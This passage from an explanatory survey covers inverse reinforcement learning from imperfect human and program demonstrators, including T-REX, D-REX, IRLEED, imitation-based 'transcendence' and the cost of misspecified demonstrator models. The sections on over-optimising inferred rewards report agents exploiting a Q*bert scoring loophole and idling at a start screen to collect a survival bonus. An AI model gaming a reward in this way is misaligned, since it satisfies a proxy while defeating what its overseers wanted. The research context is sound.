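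Without its optimal starting point, the near-optimal method learned nothing useful about the rewards, as the impossibility theorem would suggest. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the full method. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred rewards were the most useful for this demonstrator. High accuracy is difficult here because several actions are often equally good. These results illustrate Christiano's point that a model can predict a person well and still be wrong about what the person wants.

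### Why the approximate planner cost so much

When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained to copy an optimal agent scored 87.3%. Both correctly assumed the demonstrator was optimal, so the 11-point difference came from the network's planning errors.

One likely cause is that the network ran too few rounds of value iteration. Each round spreads the value of a reward only a short distance, and Shah thought that his network's planning horizon was too short to represent optimal planning exactly. This kind of error affects the inferred goal, because if the network predicts the wrong action for the true rewards, training changes the rewards to make the prediction match the demonstrator's action.

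In these grids, a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's bias did less damage than inaccurate planning. An overconfident demonstrator takes risky paths but usually heads for the best square, and a system that identifies that square can earn most of the available reward. For this demonstrator, the exact planner scored 97.5%, the near-optimal method 86.7% and the known-rewards method 82.1%. The exact planner did not account for overconfidence, but its accurate planning made up for this.

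Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise. For noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than both learning methods, so its wrong assumption reduced performance more than the learning methods' approximations did. An exact planner built with the right amount of noise might have done well with both groups, but they did not include one in the comparison.

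The scores also measure success against the maximum possible reward rather than each demonstrator's reward, so they do not show how often the system outperformed its demonstrator. The experiments had no human participants.

Shah later came to see the Boltzmann rule as a reasonable default because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected a learner that assumes this rule to mistake systematic errors for preferences. He told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" that the paper's method would matter for aligning very advanced AI.

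### Several people with different errors

Data from several people can help if they share a goal but make different mistakes. Maximum entropy IRL on their pooled demonstrations would treat the data as coming from one person and match the average features, so its policy would get only the average of their rewards.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each person's errors separately. Its method, IRLEED, assumes that everyone has the same true reward weights θ, but that person i misjudges them slightly and acts on θ + εᵢ instead. She chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, using these weights and her own rationality parameter βᵢ, which describes how reliably she acts on her judgement.

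The algorithm compares the features each person collects with the features the model predicts. It adjusts each person's εᵢ using only that person's data, and θ using everyone's data, with more weight on people who act more reliably. If a person earns less of the reward she seems to be pursuing than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers her βᵢ.

The choices alone do not determine how to divide the weights between θ and the errors. Adding 1 to a weight in θ and subtracting 1 from the corresponding weight in every εᵢ leaves every prediction unchanged. At the extreme, θ could be zero, with each person's whole goal counted as an error. To prevent this, the version of IRLEED that uses neural networks penalises large errors.

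Suppose three commuters act as though a river walk were worth 2, 3 and 4. A shared value of 3 leaves errors of −1, 0 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. A shared value of 4 leaves errors of −2, −1 and 0, whose squares add up to 5. The penalty is smallest at 3, the average, which is the right answer if the commuters' errors cancel out.

In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid-world tests, the errors did tend to cancel, because the researchers drew them at random around zero. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators misjudged the rewards but acted reliably on their judgements.

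They also tested IRLEED on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, each with three artificial demonstrators. When the demonstrators were both noisy and wrong about the rewards, IRLEED earned 1.55 times the best demonstrator's reward in the pole task and 1.28 times in the landing task. The standard IRL method it builds on earned 0.97 and 0.68 times the best demonstrator's reward. This is direct evidence that a system can outperform every demonstrator it learns from, although the demonstrators' errors had nearly the form that IRLEED assumes. With good demonstrators, IRLEED only matched the best one.

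Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested IRLEED with human data, combining an expert program's play in two Atari video games with recordings of skilled people. Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. This test is harder to interpret because the human recordings came from web browsers and differed from the test games in colour and frame rate. It shows that IRLEED could use mismatched data, but gives little evidence of whether it identified human mistakes.

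IRLEED needs a record of who produced each demonstration, but it does not need anyone to rate the demonstrators. It is not guaranteed to find the true rewards, and the researchers checked the accuracy of the inferred rewards only in the grid worlds.

### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

A researcher may also know roughly how good each demonstrator is. A racing team, for example, can observe both professional drivers and trainees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, assuming that one expert is optimal and that the researcher knows a limit on how much less reward each of the others earns from any starting state.

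An optimal expert's behaviour does not show how much worse her rejected actions are, but a weaker expert who takes one of them provides this information. Suppose an optimal commuter always goes left, and another loses at most 0.2 by always taking the middle route. The middle route is then worth between 0 and 0.2 less than the left one. If the left route closes, a system that takes the middle route will be at most 0.2 below the best remaining option.

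The weaker expert adds no information if she behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if the limit on her loss is so loose that any reward function satisfies it. Rare mistakes are also less informative. If the second commuter took the middle route only one day in ten and lost at most 0.2 per day on average, that route could be worth up to 2 less than the left one.

Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the full set of possible rewards takes at least as much data with added weaker experts as with one expert alone, and can take much more if the weaker experts choose some actions rarely. Their results are theoretical, and they left practical algorithms to later work.

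One expert is already optimal, so the weaker experts help only when the environment changes or when the system has to weigh the optimal expert's goal against something else.

### Doing without an optimal expert

In 2026, Kim and colleagues published a method that avoids assuming a planner. It doesn't need an optimal expert and uses only limits on how much worse than optimal each demonstrator can be. The commuters from the earlier example show how these limits narrow the possible rewards. One commuter always goes left, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best route, and the other always takes the middle route, which is at most 0.2 worse. As before, the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1.

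| Route | Possible reward before any data | With the first commuter's limit | With both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 to 1 | 0.27 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Middle | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| Right | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.43 |

For example, the right route can be at most 0.1 better than the left and 0.2 better than the middle. If its reward is r, the three rewards add up to at least r + (r − 0.1) + (r − 0.2), or 3r − 0.3. Since they must add up to 1, r is at most 0.43.

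A new demonstrator's data narrows the set of possible rewards only if her declared limit is below the largest loss she could have under the rewards still in the set. Here, rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 are still possible, and a demonstrator who always went right would lose 0.6 under them. A new demonstrator's data would therefore help only if her limit were below 0.6.

The two limits don't determine which route is best. Rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 satisfy both, and so do rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function under which the demonstrators, on average, beat a weak baseline such as random choice by the widest margin. In this example, the right route gets a reward of 0 under this rule because neither commuter takes it. The left route's reward can still be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.6, so either the left or the middle route could be best.

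The advantage over fitting a noisy-choice model appears when most demonstrators are poor. Suppose one person nearly always takes the best action and many others always take a worse one. Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough poor demonstrators, maximum entropy IRL can favor the worse action even when it assigns them a lower rationality parameter. With separate limits, the poor demonstrators cannot outweigh the good one. Kim and colleagues also constructed a case in which a method that learns from ranked demonstrations fails.

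In their main test, simulated travellers crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved them to other squares. Each traveller knew about one portal and ignored the others. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred rewards, so a perfect result was 0. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of maximum entropy IRL barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They declared a limit of 0.1 for every traveller, so the method did not need a separate estimate for each one in this test.

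The researchers ran a similar test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool correctly and produced incorrect calls for the rest. With all five demonstrators, the trained model ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one error 75.2% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3% across the tests, which is worse than chance. No single demonstrator had all the skills that the method combined. But the test measured only whether the method could recognise better answers, and they did not train a system to produce them.

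When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. That check requires a separate measure of good performance, which the observer often lacks.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose the man who likes the market has many colleagues with the same goal, and they all use the same misprinted map, which swaps the left and right routes. The left, middle and right routes are worth 0, 2 and 3 to them, but they behave as though the routes were worth 3, 2 and 0.

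In IRLEED's terms, every colleague overvalues the left route by 3 and undervalues the right one by 3. Recording this as a separate error for each person would incur a large penalty. Putting it in the shared reward predicts the same walks without the penalty, so IRLEED would infer that they all like the river. Data from more colleagues would strengthen that inference.

Poiani and colleagues' method would fail if the researcher chose one of these people as the optimal expert. The method would then require the left route to be the best, which rules out that person's true goal.

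The result of Kim et al.'s method depends on the declared limits. Scaled to add up to 1, the true rewards are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so a colleague who always goes left loses 0.6. A declared limit of 0.1 on this loss would exclude the true rewards. An accurate limit of 0.6 would keep them, but it would also keep rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which describe someone who likes the river.

Shah and colleagues' near-optimal method starts with a planner that uses the correct street layout. A liking for the river explains the walks without any change to that planner, so training is unlikely to discover the swap.

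Their known-rewards method could detect the colleagues' mistake from tasks with a known goal, such as the errand to buy fruit at the market, and then correctly infer that the colleagues like the market. Filan suggested creating tasks with known rewards for real people by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But such a task would reveal the colleagues' mistake only if they made it when playing for tickets as well as on the way to work.

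## Outperforming the demonstrator with ranked demonstrations, from 2019

When everyone makes the same mistake, judgements about the demonstrations might help where more demonstrations don't, because a person who does a task badly can often still tell which of two attempts went better. In 2019, a group at the University of Texas at Austin used such comparisons to train systems that scored far above every demonstration they had learned from.

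### What a ranking adds

Suppose the woman on the street wants to reach the library but keeps turning back at the square. An observer records three of her walks, each lasting ten minutes and starting at the station:

| Walk | Minutes at the station | Minutes in the square | Minutes in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Best | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A system that matched her average features would spend four of the ten minutes in the library. One that copied her most common action in each place would never get there, because she turned back in the square five times and went on only three.

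Suppose she also ranks her walks from worst to best. Compared with the worst walk, the middle one replaces two minutes at the station with two in the library, so a minute in the library must be worth more than one at the station. Compared with the middle walk, the best one replaces a minute at the station and a minute in the square with two in the library, so the library must also be worth more than the average of the other two places. The all-zero reward, which fits any unranked behaviour, violates both conditions, while a reward of 1 for each minute in the library satisfies them. The best policy for that reward is to walk straight to the library, which gives 8 minutes there, more than she managed on any walk.

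When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between two attempts rules out every set of weights that puts them in the wrong order. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) estimated in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that a randomly chosen comparison would rule out about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven would rule out about 99% of them. They added that nobody can draw comparisons at random in this way in practice.

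### T-REX

An earlier paper from the same group, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), introduced a method called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the total for attempt i, written Rᵢ, is the sum over the states it passes through. T-REX puts these totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, the one used for chatbot raters. Training adjusts the network to minimise the pairwise ranking loss, which adds up

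−log [exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))]

over all pairs in which j ranks above i.

With a reward of 1 per minute in the library, the woman's best walk totals 6 and her middle walk totals 4. The formula gives the correct order a probability of 0.88, and this pair adds 0.13 to the loss. With a reward of zero everywhere, the correct order has a probability of 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69. With a reward of −1 per minute in the library, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13.

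T-REX doesn't need a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, or even a record of the actions. It assumes noisy rationality only in the comparisons between demonstrations, so it doesn't matter how clumsy the demonstrator is, as long as the ranking is roughly right.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on video. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the demonstrations into short clips and trained on thousands of random pairs of clips, treating the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor demonstration can contain good play. For most of the Atari games they tested, they also made sure that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration started no earlier than the other one, which encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. They hid the score and the number of lives so that the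 network couldn't base its reward on them. They then used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a policy on the learned reward.

The first demonstrators were programs at various early stages of training, and the researchers ranked their attempts by the true score. In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, the best demonstration in the weakest set covered a distance of 12.5, and T-REX covered 46.9. In a one-legged hopping task, T-REX covered 15.1, compared with 3.7 for the best demonstration and 15.9 for a program trained on the true reward. T-REX failed with a four-legged "ant", covering 7.3 when the best demonstration in the stronger set had covered 54.6.

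On Atari, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, T-REX averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

A 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected during training, beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. But T-REX had more room to improve because its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse.

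### People as demonstrators and as judges

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with recordings of novice human players. They chose 12 recordings for each of five games and again ranked them by score.

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

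The first three rows are direct evidence that a system can infer a reward from human novices' play and then outscore every demonstration it learned from. The ranking came from the games' own scoring, so the test doesn't show that people can supply it.

A separate test of that question used the programs' demonstrations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a short description of each game's goal and judged which of two videos showed the better performance. The researchers took the majority view of six judgements per pair, which agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

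Less accurate judgements did not always lower the score. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the judgements were only 63% accurate, but the resulting policy scored slightly more than the one trained on perfect rankings. In the racing game Enduro, where accuracy was lowest, the score fell from 587 to nearly zero. No experiment combined human players with human judges.

Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learning program's attempts by the order in which it produced them, assuming that later ones were better. In the running task, this worked about as well as the true ranking. An observer might likewise be able to learn from watching a person practise, without asking them to compare their attempts.

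### Making the ranking automatically

D-REX, short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, removes the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. It relies on the idea that if a demonstrator is better than chance, making her behaviour more random should make it worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum describe the following steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the copy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise does what the demonstrator would.
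3. Rank the resulting attempts by noise level, with the least noisy first.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy to earn as much of that reward as possible.

Suppose the copy picks the best action 60% of the time and has many to choose from. It then errs about 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time at ε = 0.5 and nearly always at ε = 1. Events that become rarer as the noise rises, such as hitting a target, get a positive reward. Events that become more common, such as crashing, get a negative one, and events whose frequency stays the same get little weight.

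Noise cannot reveal every mistake, though, because D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than random. The man who likes the market but has the left and right routes swapped violates this assumption. He earns 0.62 a day on average, less than the 1.67 he would earn by choosing at random. Adding noise to his behaviour would improve his commute, but D-REX would rank the noisier walks as worse and infer that he likes the river.

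A demonstrator can satisfy that assumption and still have a bad habit. If a pilot flattens every loop, noise will disrupt the flattening along with everything else, so the learned reward may favour flat loops. In both cases, a ranking from someone who judged the results could correct the error, because it would not depend on what the demonstrator usually does.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

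Brown and colleagues also proved when this kind of learning is certain to beat the demonstrator. The inferred reward takes the same form as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Let e be its largest error in any state, and let d be the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the truly optimal one. The learned policy beats the demonstrator if

demonstrator's regret > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

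With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per state, the second term is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2.

An error of 0.01 in every state, discounted at 0.99, adds up to at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 over a trajectory. The inferred reward may therefore undervalue the optimal policy by up to 1 and overvalue the learned policy by up to 1, for a total gap of 2. The term d allows for imperfect training. If the learned policy is exactly optimal for the inferred reward, d can be dropped and the policy's regret is at most 2.

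Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed 100. This system will outperform a demonstrator by at least 8 if the demonstrator earns 10 less than the best policy, but it may do worse than a demonstrator who earns only 1 less. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, as long as the inferred reward is equally accurate in both cases.

The condition is hard to check because the error and the regret both depend on the true reward. The condition also depends on the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reached. If the inferred reward is nearly perfect in every state the demonstrator visited but wrong by 0.5 in one other state, the second term becomes 100 and the guarantee no longer applies.

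### How well D-REX did

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs. As a check, they trained another program on the Atari games with a reward that uses no information from the demonstrations, 1 for every time step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
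| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. It failed on Pong.

These figures overstate how reliable the method is. The researchers trained three policies per task from different random starting points and reported the best one, as they had for T-REX's Atari results. They chose it by its true score, which would be unavailable to a designer who needed to infer the reward. Even the chosen policy's scores on Hopper varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

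Some of the gains also don't show that the system inferred much about the goal. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a program rewarded just for staying in the game also beat the best demonstration. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) beat the best demonstration too, and its average of 2,700 was higher than D-REX's. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The strongest evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. Rewarding survival taught the program almost nothing in those games, while D-REX learned to play better than its demonstrator.

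### Over-optimising an inferred reward

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its cubes while avoiding enemies. D-REX's huge score came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. T-REX had learned a similar trick, repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge, though none of its demonstrations showed this.

Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's inferred reward for Q*bert did not match the true score well on attempts better than the demonstrations. The policy nevertheless scored 32,346, about 40 times the best demonstration, so a high score does not prove that the system inferred the goal correctly. With the Mechanical Turk rankings, which were only 76% accurate, T-REX scored 66,082.

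Optimising the inferred reward often leads to behaviour far from anything the demonstrator did. The ranking provides little information about the reward there, so the result depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. In Q*bert, this led the agent to exploit a loophole that the game also rewards. The demonstrator was a program trained to maximise its score, so the loophole was a success by that standard, though a person who wanted to see the game played well might disagree.

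In other games, extrapolation rewarded the wrong behaviour. The T-REX reward for Pong favoured long games with close scores. In early versions of D-REX, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies collected it by staying at the start screen. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last, which they could do because they already knew that doing nothing was bad.

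A reward can fit the ranking of the woman's three walks perfectly and still lead to a bad policy. Rewards of 0, 1.5 and 1 for the station, square and library put her walks in the right order, and multiplying all three by 10 brings the ranking loss close to zero. But the best policy for these rewards is to pace between the square and the library. Over ten minutes, pacing earns 11.5 before scaling, compared with 9.5 for walking straight to the library and staying. If she cares only about time in the library, pacing is worse than her own best walk, because it gives her 4 minutes there instead of 6.

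None of her walks included that kind of pacing. If the observer recorded one that did and she ranked it below her best walk, the faulty reward would no longer fit her rankings. Optimising a reward can show which comparison to ask for next, if someone is available to judge the result.

### Later work on ranked and mixed demonstrations

One response to these problems is to avoid learning a reward. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) argue that a learned reward can become a bottleneck. (They are a different group from the one that tried to learn biases from data.) Their method assumes that people aim for results that are good enough, and tries to beat each demonstration on every cost in a list.

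For cost k, the policy's shortfall against a demonstration is

max(0, αₖ × (policy's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1),

where αₖ sets how wide a margin of victory the method aims for. Suppose a spacecraft pilot lands 4 metres from the pad with a wobble of 3, while the policy lands 2 metres away with a wobble of 4. With αₖ = 1 for both costs, the shortfall is 0 for distance and 2 for wobble, so training works on the wobble. Demonstrations that the policy already beats comfortably add nothing, which means the method concentrates on the best ones without a ranking.

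A policy with no shortfall is at least as good as the demonstration, no matter how the demonstrator weighs the costs. Like Syed and Schapire's guarantee, this depends on the designer knowing that less of each cost is better. The researchers report that, across a range of tasks, their policies had much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than those from existing imitation methods, but they describe the true rewards their policies earned as only competitive.

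Kim and colleagues, whose method uses declared limits on each demonstrator's regret, identified two gaps in the theory of ranked demonstrations. First, the theory guarantees a better policy but not the right reward, which matters if the system will later use that reward elsewhere. Second, it needs a strict order, so two couriers who are equally good overall, one fast and one careful, cannot be ranked, although a system could learn from both. In their example of ranking failing, the data nearly determine which rewards are right, but the ranking loss still selects one that is wrong by a fixed amount.

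Some recent work on robots returns to copying demonstrations, but does so selectively. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a model to estimate how useful each part of a demonstration is, using the demonstrators' retries as a signal, and gives less weight to parts with mistakes. This can filter out a fumbled grasp, but the robot still learns from demonstrated actions.

### Surpassing people by imitation alone

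A system can also outperform its demonstrators without inferring a reward, if the demonstrators make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network trained only on games by players rated below a certain level. It learned only to predict the next character in the record, without access to the board or the rules.

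The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a network picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts the players would, and near zero it almost always picks the move with the highest predicted probability.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the low temperature is necessary if all the players face the same positions equally often. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator earns the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's reward. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. If every player finds the right move 40% of the time and their mistakes are spread over many different moves, the right move gets the most votes in every position.

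The same thing works with one person whose errors are random, such as the man who likes the river and usually goes left.

In the chess tests, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, probably those where a typical player might blunder.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of stronger players, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They stress that their results demonstrate the removal of errors and are not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond a human expert.

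*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a network trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The method fails when experts share a misconception, because the wrong answer is then the most common one.

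Imitation can still succeed in that case if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about codes 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each is right half the time across the two subjects. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text about codes, a network that reproduces the text faithfully will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even without a low temperature. Abreu and colleagues also describe a network that combines facts known to different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

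### When the gain needs an inferred reward

Copying the most common choice is enough only when that choice is also the best one. The woman on the street usually turns back at the square, so the system needs the ranking to learn that going on is better.

Good performance can require actions that are rare or absent in the demonstrations. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32, a method that copied the demonstrations scored 13, and T-REX scored 221. Letting the demonstrators vote on each action could not have produced T-REX's policy. The system needed a measure of better performance, and then had to practise until it learned how to achieve it.

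That measure can also come from a designer, as in Syed and Schapire's method, or from a rule such as rewarding survival. An inferred reward is most useful when nobody can write such a rule, but it then depends on the quality of the ranking. If the man with the swapped routes ranked his walks by a misprinted map instead of by how much he enjoyed them, the system would still infer that he likes the river.

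## How much a wrong demonstrator model costs, 2017 to 2026

No demonstrator model fits a real person exactly. Misspecification is the mismatch between the model and how the person actually chooses, and from 2017 researchers tried to work out how much harm it does. Their results can seem inconsistent because in some studies a tiny mismatch ruins the inferred reward, in others the harm grows in proportion to the mismatch, and in a few cases the mismatch does no harm on average.

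### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that an observer can misjudge the actions open to a person, the information she has and her long-term plans. If the observer wrongly believes that she could have done something, it will infer that she prefers not to do it.

Even recognising an action can require an assumption about values. Suppose a camera records a pilot hitting back by reflex when attacked. People could disagree about whether the blow reveals anything about what the pilot wants, but software that labels the actions in the video builds in an answer before inference begins. The IRL algorithm cannot correct that answer because it has no data on the mental process behind the blow.

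An observer can misjudge what a person knows, as in the case of the man who has the routes to work swapped. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password likes resetting it.

To illustrate the problem with plans, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer has to infer how much she values finishing. They compared a model that allows only for random errors with one that also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After she has waited six days, the noise-only model gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort.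 Once she does the task, the best explanation under that model is that her choices are very noisy, and its estimate returns almost to where it started. The model with hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care about finishing.

Longer plans make it easier for a wrong explanation to fit the behaviour better than the right one. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal should do better, but small flaws elsewhere in it can cancel the advantage. If it gives her actual behaviour a probability of 90% each day, while the wrong model gives 99.9% on each of the first 99 days and 0.1% on the last, the data favour the wrong model by about 34 to 1.

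Steinhardt and Evans accept that a model with the right goal might also predict finer details, such as how she goes about the task, but they note that understanding a mechanism does not guarantee better predictions. For years, language models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, here the one for day 100.

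The available data make this worse. Internet services mostly hold short records of many people, and these are too short to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. Longer records have gaps too. A log of someone's browsing may show her reading course notes, but not the exam she was preparing for.

### Biases as changes to one equation

These examples show how a wrong model can mislead, but not how often or how badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect for several biases in a common framework. They started from the Bellman update, the step that value iteration repeats to find the value of each state:

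V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Changing one part of this equation gives a demonstrator with a particular bias.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Replace it with an average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
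| P | Give good or bad outcomes extra weight | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Compress large rewards and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion |
| r + γV | Replace the sum with a maximum | Caring only about the best moment |
| γ | Lower it, plan only h steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated these demonstrators instead of recruiting people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and asking someone for theirs requires assumptions about how well they can report it.

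They measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigns to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer who learns nothing keeps the log loss of the prior.

### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues first gave the observer the correct model of each demonstrator. They generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions, and computed the exact posterior after 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. Every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the reward more accurately than from perfectly rational behaviour, which they had expected to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps, the observer's inference was most accurate when the demonstrator had a strong optimism bias.

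The comparison somewhat favours the biases because it uses each one at its best strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. But the result was similar in a small gridworld with icy squares, holes and two rewards of unknown size.

The clearest explanation comes from their driving simulation, in which a driver wants to keep up her speed while moving into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. There are four possible reward functions, which differ only in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four. A myopic driver, who plans three or five steps ahead, also merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if she cares enough about it. Her myopia makes her behaviour depend on her preference, so an observer who knows she is myopic can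 learn the preference from what she does.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Reduction from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With four equally likely reward functions, the prior has a log loss of log 4 = 1.386. The far-sighted driver therefore reveals almost nothing. The reductions for the other two drivers are as expected if two of the four preferences lead to overtaking at a horizon of three steps and one does at five.

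A second inference method, which searches for a single best set of reward weights, gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true weights was 0.999 for the driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.350 for the one who planned seven. However, the search started at the true weights, which would be impossible in practice.

Chan and colleagues also proved that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's errors show how much better one action is than another, as with the three routes to work, while a perfect demonstrator's choices show only which is better. The proof assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities. With β = 1, distinguishing a difference of 5 from a difference of 6 requires distinguishing an error rate of 0.67% from one of 0.25%, which would take hundreds of observations.

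Learning more about someone's reward also does not necessarily let a system do better than she does. The far-sighted driver reveals nothing about her preference because merging is the best action for all four. A system that copied her would drive well on that road and would need to know her preference only elsewhere. Chan and colleagues make the same point and give an example in which a rational demonstrator reveals too little to find the best policy once the environment changes, while a Boltzmann-rational one reveals enough.

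They suggest that people might learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly to help a robot understand them, much as the human in an assistance game gives up a little reward to teach the robot. They did not test this on people.

### When a wrong model is worse than the prior

Chan and colleagues then had the observer wrongly treat all the biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In both the random MDPs and the driving simulation, this error harmed inference far more than any difference between correctly modelled biases did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

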